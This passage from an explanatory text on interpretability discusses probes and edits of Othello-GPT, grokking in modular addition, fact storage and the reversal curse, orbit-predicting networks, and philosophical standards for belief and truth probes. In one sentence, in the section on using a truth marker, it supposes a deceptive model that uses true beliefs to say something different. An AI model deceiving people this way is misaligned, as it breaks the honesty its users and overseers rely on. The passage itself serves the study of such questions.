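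After training, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. This copy still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time on games that could begin with any of the four, so it can't have been looking up whole games.

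They then trained probes to work out from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, only a little better than they did on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got 26% wrong on the untrained network, so the probe wasn't working out the board from the moves by itself.

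To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc there. The method is the gradient descent used in training, except that it changes the activations *x* and leaves the weights alone:

*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*

Here *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and *α* sets the step size. They had to repeat the edit in each later layer because those layers also used activations from earlier moves, which still carried information about the real board.

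Suppose a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black disc. Black can play in the empty square and trap the white disc. If an edit to the network's board information turns the white disc black, that move should become illegal unless it traps a disc in another direction. The edit doesn't change the list of moves played, so a network that ignored the board information would still predict the move. Li and colleagues found that their edits could control the network's predictions, which is strong evidence that it uses this information.

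Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a simpler code, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Linear probes work well if they are trained to identify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. The first linear probes failed because a disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. This is the same pattern as the XOR of two coin flips, which no linear reader could extract. The information was in a linear form, but the probes were trained to identify the wrong property. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information.

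The simpler code also allows simpler edits. Yetman reports that adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer changes a disc from "yours" to "mine", and the predicted moves change to match. But the network doesn't always depend on the board. Late in a game, it often predicts a move before it finishes computing the board, probably because nearly every empty square is legal by then.

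Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned similar features of the board, which the researchers matched to the real board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. So the original result extends beyond one small network, although similar features don't show that all seven models use them in the same way.

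Researchers also disagree about how such a network works out the board. It might apply one general procedure to every line of discs, or it might have learned many local rules. For example, one rule could be that if a player has just moved to C4, and D4 holds an opponent's disc and E4 one of the player's own, the disc on D4 flips. The test with the missing opening can't distinguish between these possibilities, because local rules learned from other games would still work after an unfamiliar first move.

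Even if the network uses only local rules, the editing experiments still show that it computes something like a board and uses it. But local rules would undermine the claim that it has learned the rules of Othello in general. Yetman distinguishes between representing a rule and merely conforming to it, as a driver does who always turns right when lost because right turns feel more comfortable. Testing the network on rare positions, such as very long lines of trapped discs, could help show whether it has learned a general procedure. Such a procedure should handle these positions as well as any others, while a set of local rules might have gaps that an average over ordinary games would hardly reveal.

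### How an edit can mislead

An intervention may have no effect even though the network was using the information it targeted, because networks often contain backups. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Both were burning the house, but preventing only one wouldn't have saved it. Researchers can look for backups by rerunning the network on the same input and removing the possible causes separately and together.

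An edit can also have an effect for the wrong reason. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and said it was the bridge. Since these effects involved the bridge, they suggest that the pattern did too. But Harding warns that activations pushed far outside their usual range can produce strange behaviour, so milder edits would be better evidence of what the model normally does.

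Researchers often edit one direction in a network's activations, which is a weighted mix of them, by giving it the value it had on a different input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this edit can change the output exactly as predicted even though the network never normally uses that direction.

A network with three activations shows how this happens. Suppose its output is *x*₁ + 2*x*₃, where a positive number means a singular verb. The first activation, *x*₁, records whether a noun is singular (1) or plural (−1). The second, *x*₂, records the same thing but does not affect the output. The third, *x*₃, is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

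| Input | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plural noun | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Singular noun after the edit | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The edit changes an equal mix of the second and third activations. Their sum is 1 for the singular noun and −1 for the plural one, so a probe that reads the sum will always be right. To give the singular noun the plural value, the edit lowers both activations by 1. This switches on the third activation, and the network chooses a plural verb. Without the edit, the network uses only the first activation to choose the verb, but a researcher who saw this result might conclude that it stores number in the mix and uses that instead.

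Harding's conditions would catch this case, because a probe that reads the first activation would still indicate a singular noun after the edit. Using only one probe could easily mislead a researcher. A researcher can also make the same swap on each activation in the mix separately. Swapping the second has no effect because nothing reads it, and swapping the third has no effect because it is 0 for both nouns.

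An edit isn't necessarily misleading because it includes activations the network doesn't use. Information in real networks is usually spread over many activations, so even a good edit will include some unused ones. If you edited an equal mix of the first and second activations instead, the output would change because of the first, which the network does use. The edit misleads only if the part that changes the output doesn't normally vary with the property. Makelov and colleagues likewise conclude that this kind of editing needs additional evidence, not that it is useless.

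### When the mapping does the work

To test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers choose a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. An algorithm for Othello, for example, might first work out the state of the board and then list the legal moves, and one of its variables might be the colour of the disc on E6. The researchers change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two still give the same output. If they always do, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network.

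Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under reasonable assumptions this test is trivial if any mapping is allowed, because every network can then be matched to every algorithm. Roughly, if the activations still determine the full list of moves, a powerful mapping can recover the list and compute the board itself. An edit to the board can then be mapped to any activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give. The network would pass even if it had never computed a board. Dennett's chess-playing pattern in the Game of Life raised the same difficulty.

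The usual solution is to allow only linear mappings. This is partly justified, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs and so can use linearly coded information in a single step. But a network with several layers left could use a more complicated code. Baker and colleagues point out that in brains a linear mapping may be too weak, because single neurons can perform non-linear computations, and too powerful, because a neuron connects to only some of the others and can't take a weighted sum of them all. Linear mappings worked for Othello-GPT, but only once researchers had found the right property to look for. Whether networks generally store information this way is an empirical question, so linearity can't be part of the definition of use.

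Harding's approach suggests a better-motivated limit: a mapping shouldn't be able to do more than the part of the network that comes after the activations. If two layers remain, a mapping that needs ten layers of computation can't describe how the network uses the information. But this is only an upper limit, and it is very loose for activations near the start of a large network. *Pareto Probing* (2020) had already argued that probes should balance accuracy against complexity, and that researchers could easily game either measure alone. Considering both measures shows the trade-off but doesn't determine how much complexity to allow. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to strike the balance once non-linear mappings are allowed.

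I think the most useful restriction is to test the same class of mappings on an untrained network, or on a trained network with a deliberately wrong algorithm. If the mappings succeed there too, the success comes from the mappings rather than from what the network learned. This test applies the idea behind control tasks to interventions, and it doesn't require knowing in advance how networks store information. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes pass a version of it, because they could read the board from the trained network but not from the untrained one. Repeating the editing experiment on an untrained network would be even more convincing.

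Such a comparison can show that training produced something that fits the algorithm, but another algorithm might fit even better. How close the fit must be also depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that any interpretation of a network holds only at a chosen level of precision, and that someone must also choose how to measure precision. "Othello-GPT uses the board to choose its moves" is a good explanation of most of a game, but it may be the wrong one for someone who wants to predict the last few moves.

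## Memorized lists and general structure in the weights

Researchers disagree about whether Othello-GPT works out the board with one general procedure or with many local rules, and in most games the difference wouldn't show. The same question arises for anything that training leaves in a network's weights. A network that answers a thousand questions correctly may contain a thousand separate answers, or a much smaller structure that produces them all. Philosophers of language debated this difference decades before anyone could look for it in a network.

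### One hundred sentences or twenty words

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans described a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are a hundred sentences. The names include "a" for John and "b" for Harry, and the predicates include "F" for bald and "G" for happy. One speaker might memorize all hundred sentences and their meanings, while another might learn the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Both would understand every sentence, so a vocabulary test could not distinguish them.

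Evans claimed that you could still tell the two speakers apart by how they gain and lose abilities. Suppose both learn that a new sentence, "Fk", means that Mary is bald. The speaker with the rule can now understand "Gk" as well, while the speaker with the list has only added one entry. If the speaker with the rule forgets what "F" means, they lose ten sentences at once, but the speaker with the list could lose any single sentence and keep the rest.

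*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post reviewing this debate, describes a case invented by the philosopher Martin Davies. A speaker stores the meanings of all hundred sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences containing one name. The loss looks like damage to a rule, but the speaker has only a list. Davies therefore also considered how speakers revise meanings. A speaker with the rule who learns that "F" really means "grey-haired" corrects ten sentences in one step, while a speaker with a list has to correct ten entries. According to the post, this may not settle the matter, because someone might invent a similar case for revision.

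The nutrient case is a warning for anyone who experiments on networks. If deleting some weights removes a group of facts, one structure may have produced them all, or the facts may be separate and only share those weights.

Evans said that the speaker with the rule has tacit knowledge of it, which he understood as a set of dispositions, one for each word. Wright (1986) explains that, on this view, the right theory of a speaker's language depends on the causal structure of the speaker's brain. But Evans didn't think tacit knowledge was the same kind of state as ordinary knowledge or belief. He compared it to the state of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. A person who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it too, but can also warn their family, eat tiny amounts to build up resistance, or eat just enough to get sick and miss an unwelcome engagement. The rat's state only makes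 it avoid the food. Similarly, a speaker uses tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule only to speak and understand, and Evans called this knowledge "inferentially insulated" from the speaker's other thoughts.

The philosopher Stephen Stich made a related point in 1978. Beliefs combine freely with one another to produce new beliefs, but many of the states behind perception and speech don't. For example, you might follow a certain rule of grammar every day and also believe that if English has that rule, a famous linguist is wrong. You still wouldn't conclude that the linguist is wrong, because the state that guides your speech isn't available as a premise.

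So a stored structure can be general in two ways. It can cover many cases, as the rule covers sentences the speaker has never heard, and it can have many uses, as the belief about poison does. Structures in neural networks often have one kind of generality without the other.

### Tacit knowledge in a language model

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the sense Davies developed. Davies's main condition is that a single mechanism should be responsible for all the inputs and outputs that share a pattern of meaning. Suppose a network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and many similar phrases with "Paris". The network meets the condition if one internal structure links all these phrases to Paris, but not if each phrase has a separate route to the answer, even though the answers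 are the same.

Davies himself thought that neural networks couldn't meet his conditions. He also required similar inputs to share some physical feature that sends them to the same mechanism, and a network's activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the activations only need to be close enough for the later layers to treat them the same way, and language models give similar lists of numbers to words with similar meanings.

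Her main evidence is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues of GPT-J, an early language model. To find the activations that mattered most for a fact, they corrupted all the activations and restored them a few at a time until the right answer returned. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then edited the weights there to change individual facts. Each change usually carried over to other wordings of the same fact and mostly left other facts alone. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model gave directions to it that went past the Brandenburg Gate.

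Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or changed unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that editing other layers worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored the fact. The evidence also concerns only one kind of generality. A structure that links the Eiffel Tower to Paris in every wording has many uses, but it is still a single entry about one tower, and nobody could work out from it where the Brandenburg Gate is.

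### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

The clearest example of a rule that covers new cases comes from arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 makes 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, to write down, so a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule fits on one line.

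The main network had over 200,000 weights, more than enough to store the table, so its size doesn't rule out memorizing. A language model, by contrast, is far too small to store Block's table of whole conversations.

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right, but it kept getting nearly all the test sums wrong until about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training sums. Its accuracy on the test sums then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

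By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into a position on a circle. In the simplest version, the number *a* would be *a*/113 of a full turn. To add 100 and 20, you turn through 100/113 of the circle and then through another 20/113, which takes you once round and on to 7. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and combines two positions using identities from school trigonometry, such as

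cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, where the whole number *k* is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. For every possible answer *c*, the network then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 when *c* is correct and smaller otherwise.

On one circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too low scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The same wrong answer scores −0.99 at *k* = 35, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all five.

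Interventions supported this account. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the network's output at these five frequencies, its loss fell by 70%, so the other parts had been making its predictions worse. When they instead removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

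They then measured two losses at earlier stages of training. The loss on the training sums without the five frequencies shows how well the network could do by memorizing alone. The loss with only the five frequencies shows how far the general method had developed.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on training sums | Loss on new sums | Training loss without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five frequencies |
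|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

In the middle phase, the network's answers hardly change, but it comes to depend on the circles even for sums it had already memorized. It still gets new sums wrong because, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the memorized part adds noise that drowns out the general method. Accuracy on new sums jumps only when training removes that part. So for thousands of epochs, anyone who judged the network by its answers would have missed the general rule already forming in its weights.

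Training removes the list because of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the loss counteracts it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never moved from the list to the rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports an explanation by Vikrant Varma and colleagues. A list needs more weight for every sum it contains, while the rule needs the same amount however many sums there are. Weight decay should therefore favor the rule only when there are enough examples, much as epiplexity depends on how much data a program has to describe. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would go back to memorizing if its training continued on a small enough set of sums, and their tests confirmed this.

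This network passes Evans's tests well. It starts to get the new sums right together, and damage to one frequency affects sums of every kind. But the two measures of progress depend on knowing the finished algorithm, so they can't reveal a rule that nobody has identified yet. Two networks trained on the same task can also agree on every sum while using different general rules. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, who found that some networks use a method like the one above, which they called Clock, and others use a different method with circles, which they called Pizza.

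### Facts that a model can recite but not report

Much of what people want language models to know can't be derived from a rule. For example, you can't work out where a woman was born from her name. A model has to memorize such facts, but it can do so in better or worse ways.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained networks from scratch on these biographies alone. They then trained the networks on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them with the same kinds of question about the other half. Before the test, the networks had been trained on the biographies of everyone in it and on examples of how to answer such questions.

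When each person had only one biography, the networks could recite it almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time. Yet they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. The problem persisted with larger networks, more than a thousand passes through the biographies, and many different settings for the question training, but changing the biographies fixed it.

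| Biographies in the original training | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five per person, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, in different words and orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each fact from the activations at different points in a biography. In networks that had seen only one version of each biography, the probes' accuracy for the employer stayed at around 2% from the person's name until the words immediately before the employer, then jumped to nearly 100%. The networks had apparently learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta". That is enough to recite the biography, where those details come before the employer, but not to answer a question that gives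 only the name. Consistent with this, the networks answered 33% of questions about birth dates, which always came straight after the name. With five varied biographies per person, probes could identify all six facts as soon as the name had appeared.

The networks with one biography per person are very close to data recorders. Their weights determine where Anya works, but that fact can be easily extracted only by using most of her biography as input. Similarly, some people can say which letter comes after Q only by reciting part of the alphabet, and we still say they know it. A model might well succeed in the same way if it wrote out Anya's biography before answering, because it could then use its own text to find the answer. If so, whether it knows where she works partly depends on whether we count that extra step as something the model does for itself.

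How a fact gets into the weights matters, as well as how often it appears. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, rather than adding them later, the networks answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Varying the biographies of only some people, whom the researchers called celebrities, also improved answers about everyone else. So the networks seem to have learned a general way of storing facts by name, although they still stored each fact separately. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a version of these biographies because no fact in them follows from any other, and it also treats varied wording as crucial.

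### The reversal curse

Training on paraphrases of a fact doesn't help if the name and description always come in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each group had 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each. The name always came first in one group, and the description always came first in another. They then asked the model about the facts in both directions.

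| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given a description, the models assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same dataset. Changing the model's size, adding other facts that appeared in both orders, and enlarging the dataset did not change this result.

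Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those parents' names, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and its later training may have made it less likely to answer questions about private individuals. But the smaller Llama-1 models, which hadn't had such training, showed the same pattern.

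The models could reverse a fact when it was in their activations, but not when it was only in their weights. If the sentence about Daphne Barrington appeared in the prompt, they could easily name the film's director. In Stich's terms, the fact in the weights was unavailable as a premise until something brought it into the text. A model that reasons in writing would first have to come up with Tom Cruise's name, but it could then recall that his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and reverse the sentence.

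Later work showed that the reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which is trained partly by filling in gaps in text. After both had learned the same kind of invented facts, GLM got about 80% right on a reversal test where Llama got 0%. A different method of further training raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, with names left intact. For the same amount of computing, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained only on ordinary text.

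The curse is therefore not a limit on what neural networks can store. But a model that can answer in both directions may still have two separate entries for the same fact, especially if it saw every sentence in both orders. Researchers could check this with Davies's test of revision by editing the model so that it names a different woman as Tom Cruise's mother, and then asking it who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. If it still answers "Tom Cruise", it probably stored the fact twice.

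### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also learn something that covers a huge range of new cases but has only one use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions. The network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it had never seen.

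Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law that applies to much else: the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network was more like Kepler or Newton. They reasoned that how a system generalizes from a few new examples shows what it has learned, so a network that already computed forces should quickly learn to output them.

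The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces on the planets in our own solar system and asked it to predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted its predictions. Five separate samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, they did the same with a model that received the planets' true masses, velocities and relative positions, and got Newton's law every time.

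They found something similar in Othello. Networks that could nearly always name a legal move made little use of the board when learning new tasks. One measure was how often a network gave the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. A network of the kind used in language models scored 0.703 after learning to predict moves, and 0.708 without that training. Another type of network, trained to draw the board, often got squares wrong, but in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

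This doesn't contradict the editing experiments on Othello-GPT. A network can use its information about the board to choose a move without being able to use it for anything else, just as Evans's speaker uses a rule of grammar only for speech. The new tasks therefore test how many uses a structure has, not whether it exists. The orbit network could have computed something like a force while predicting positions and still been slow to learn to report it.

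*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the orbit network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and by the end it had learned only roughly which bins were close together. Without an accurate representation of distance, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

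Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks ordinary coordinates, and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many earlier positions a network could see. With 100 positions, linear probes explained about 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's size and shape, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. With just two positions, the results were reversed, and probes for the force explained about 99.9%.

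There is a simple reason why two positions should favour Newton. If a planet was at *x*₁ and is now at *x*₂, it will next be at roughly

*x*₃ = 2*x*₂ − *x*₁ + *a*(Δ*t*)²

where *a* is its acceleration and Δ*t* is the time between observations. The first two terms just continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The only thing left to work out is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that can see 100 positions can fit a curve instead.

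These results come from a simpler problem, with one planet, a fixed sun and a single interval between observations. They also rely on probes alone, so the networks might not use the force that the probes detect. Still, they make it much less likely that such networks are in principle unable to learn Newton's law.

Liu and colleagues describe the networks that fit ellipses as effectively memorizing, which seems too strong. An ellipse takes only a few numbers to specify and predicts positions indefinitely far ahead, and these networks made more accurate predictions than the ones whose method resembled Newton's. Fitting ellipses would fail if a second star passed by, whereas Newton's law would still apply. But Newton's law also fails in very strong gravity. Both are general rules, though Newton's covers more cases.

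### Does knowledge have to be general?

A memorized list may count as knowledge even if it contains no rule that covers new cases. People know many isolated facts, such as a friend's phone number, that they could not work out from anything else.

Covering new cases matters for a different reason. Without a general rule, a network can get them right only by luck. Suppose the addition network has so far only memorized its training sums, and it gets a new one right. It had roughly a 1 in 113 chance of doing that, and its success is luck rather than knowledge. Its answers to the training sums aren't lucky in this way, because training adjusted the weights until those answers were correct. So a list can contain knowledge, but only of the cases on it.

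A known phone number differs from Anya's recited biography mainly in that you can use it in more ways. You can dial your friend's number, read it out, or notice that it ends in the same digits as your own. If it appears on your screen, you may realise who is calling, which is the reversal GPT-3 couldn't do. But some people can enter their bank card's PIN only by letting their fingers follow the usual pattern, and couldn't tell you the digits. We might say they know the PIN, but we'd say so less confidently than if they could also write it down.

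By this standard, GPT-4 knew who Tom Cruise's mother is, since it could presumably answer in many different wordings, though it knew this less fully than a person who can also name her son. The addition network's rule, by contrast, covers every possible sum, but the network can't use it to subtract, check someone else's answer or decide anything. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* argues that a speaker's tacit rules aren't knowledge at all, because they have no connection to the speaker's reasons or concepts, and the same argument would apply to the network. Unlike a stopped clock, the network is right by more than luck, but it has nothing else for the rule to combine with. The person who believes that a food is poisonous can act on that belief in many ways only because they also have a family to warn, a reputation to protect and opinions about how poisons work.

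## What makes a representation a belief

Suppose a language model is processing a detective novel in which a gardener tells the police that the butler is guilty. Some pattern in the model's activations may represent the claim that the butler is guilty, and interventions might show that the model uses this pattern to choose its next words. This wouldn't show that the model believes the claim. The model might be treating it as the gardener's opinion, as a lie, or as true only in the novel. People can likewise suppose, hope or doubt that it will rain tomorrow, and they represent the same claim each time without necessarily believing it.

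Philosophers call states like believing, wanting and supposing propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, a claim that can be true or false. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers who study the insides of AI systems should try to identify these attitudes. If you find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, you don't know whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, since believing that a war has broken out is different from having a war as a goal.

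Chalmers's long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, a program that would list a system's attitudes as they arise. For a chess system, the log might show the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. Current methods are far from this, partly because most probes test for a single proposition chosen in advance. Chalmers describes a partial exception from 2024, in which Feng and colleagues trained probes to find names and countries in a model's activations and match each name to its country. They could then read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Even this doesn't show whether the model believes the proposition, because it may represent where Greg lives only as part of a story.

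### Truth as the standard of correctness

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish belief from other attitudes, such as imagining, by its standard of correctness, which is truth. You can imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake. But if you believe it when you aren't, your belief is defective just because it is false, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen.

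This is a problem for models that have only been pretrained, because pretraining favours states that help predict text, whether or not they are true. Suppose a network could predict what people write about sunrises most efficiently by representing the Sun as moving round the Earth. That representation would not be a mistake by the standard of pretraining. Hofweber and colleagues therefore think a pretrained network could contain a model of the whole world and still have no beliefs. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, they think feedback can change this if it rewards truthful answers.

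Teleosemantics also appeals to a system's history, but uses it to explain what a state represents. Hofweber and colleagues grant that a network's states represent the world, and use the network's history to decide whether any of those states are beliefs.

Evolution rewarded our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, not for believing truths, as the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. If a state can't be a belief when its accuracy is only a means to something else, it is unclear how people came to have beliefs. One could reply that evolution helped people survive by giving them states whose function is to be true. But pretraining might have made networks good at prediction in the same way. So the argument shows only that pretraining needn't produce beliefs. Finding out whether it has requires looking inside the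 particular network.

### Four standards for a marker of truth

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for an internal marker of truth, something like a tag that a network attaches to a claim and then uses, along with other information, to decide what to output. They don't think every believer needs one, since people's behaviour is usually enough to show what they believe. But you can't pay a language model for winning a bet, so they doubted that its choices would reveal stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder did later get fairly consistent answers from capable models by describing bets to them. Another reason to look inside is that researchers have far better access to the internals of a network than to those of a brain.

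Their four standards for such a marker are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a marker meets them overall, the more sense it makes to call the marked states beliefs.

An accurate marker is usually right about things the model should have learned, such as the capital of France. Accuracy is required because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well, and a marker that was mostly wrong couldn't explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy rather than reasonableness because reasonableness is much harder to test, though this may seem unfair to a model trained on nothing but lies. Accuracy isn't enough, because researchers can measure it only on settled questions, where true statements tend to share other properties. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also easy to check online and accepted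 by most people in the West. A marker for either of those properties would score just as well.

Coherence means that the marker gives opposite verdicts on a claim and its negation, and the same verdict on a claim however it is worded. If it marked "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false, researchers couldn't tell what the model believed. A marker that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent marker won't mark both "the number is even" and "the number is odd" as true. The weakness of this standard is that falsehoods can be coherent too. For example, the claims that are true in the Sherlock Holmes stories fit together about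 as well as true claims about the real London.

If a marker is uniform, researchers can read it the same way whatever the subject. A probe trained on claims about cities would then also work on claims about chemistry, including claims that nobody has settled yet, which is largely why people want such a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that requiring uniformity is partly practical. A network that used a different code for every subject might still track the truth, but researchers would struggle to find its beliefs. Uniformity also doesn't guarantee that the marker represents truth, because a marker for "most people accept this" could apply to every subject too.

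The use criterion requires the network to rely on the marker as one relies on a belief. Suppose a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain picks the umbrella. Researchers then push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If it now picks the newspaper, it was probably treating that claim as true before. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief's effects depend on the system's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they use them to say different things. Use alone doesn't make a representation a belief, because goals and suppositions also affect what a system does.

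### The first truth probes

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small networks, called probes, to separate true statements from false ones using only a language model's activations. They selected the probes for accuracy, which was high, but their statements, such as "Penguins can fly", contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein report that when they added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would score about 50%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem, so the probes had not found a coherent marker of truth.

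Collin Burns and colleagues had tried a different approach in 2022, which needed no labels saying which statements were true. Their method looks for coherence. It takes a statement and its negation and searches for a probe whose probabilities for the two, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, make this sum as small as possible:

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes probabilities near 0.5. A probe that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 gets a total of 0.25, while one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.01.

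The formula doesn't refer to truth, so any property that a statement has and its negation lacks satisfies it equally well. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method can pick out such properties. For example, when they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the resulting probes often tracked her opinion, and a test for belief has to exclude markers of someone else's opinion.

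The same year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a single direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. One simple way to find it is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. They also tested use by pushing activations along this direction and checking whether this changed how the model classified a statement. But the direction seemed to differ even between closely related groups, such as positive and negative statements about cities, which was some evidence against uniformity.

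### How far truth probes generalize

Most later studies score a probe by AUROC, which measures how often it ranks a true statement above a false one. Guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but ranks the false ones above the true ones.

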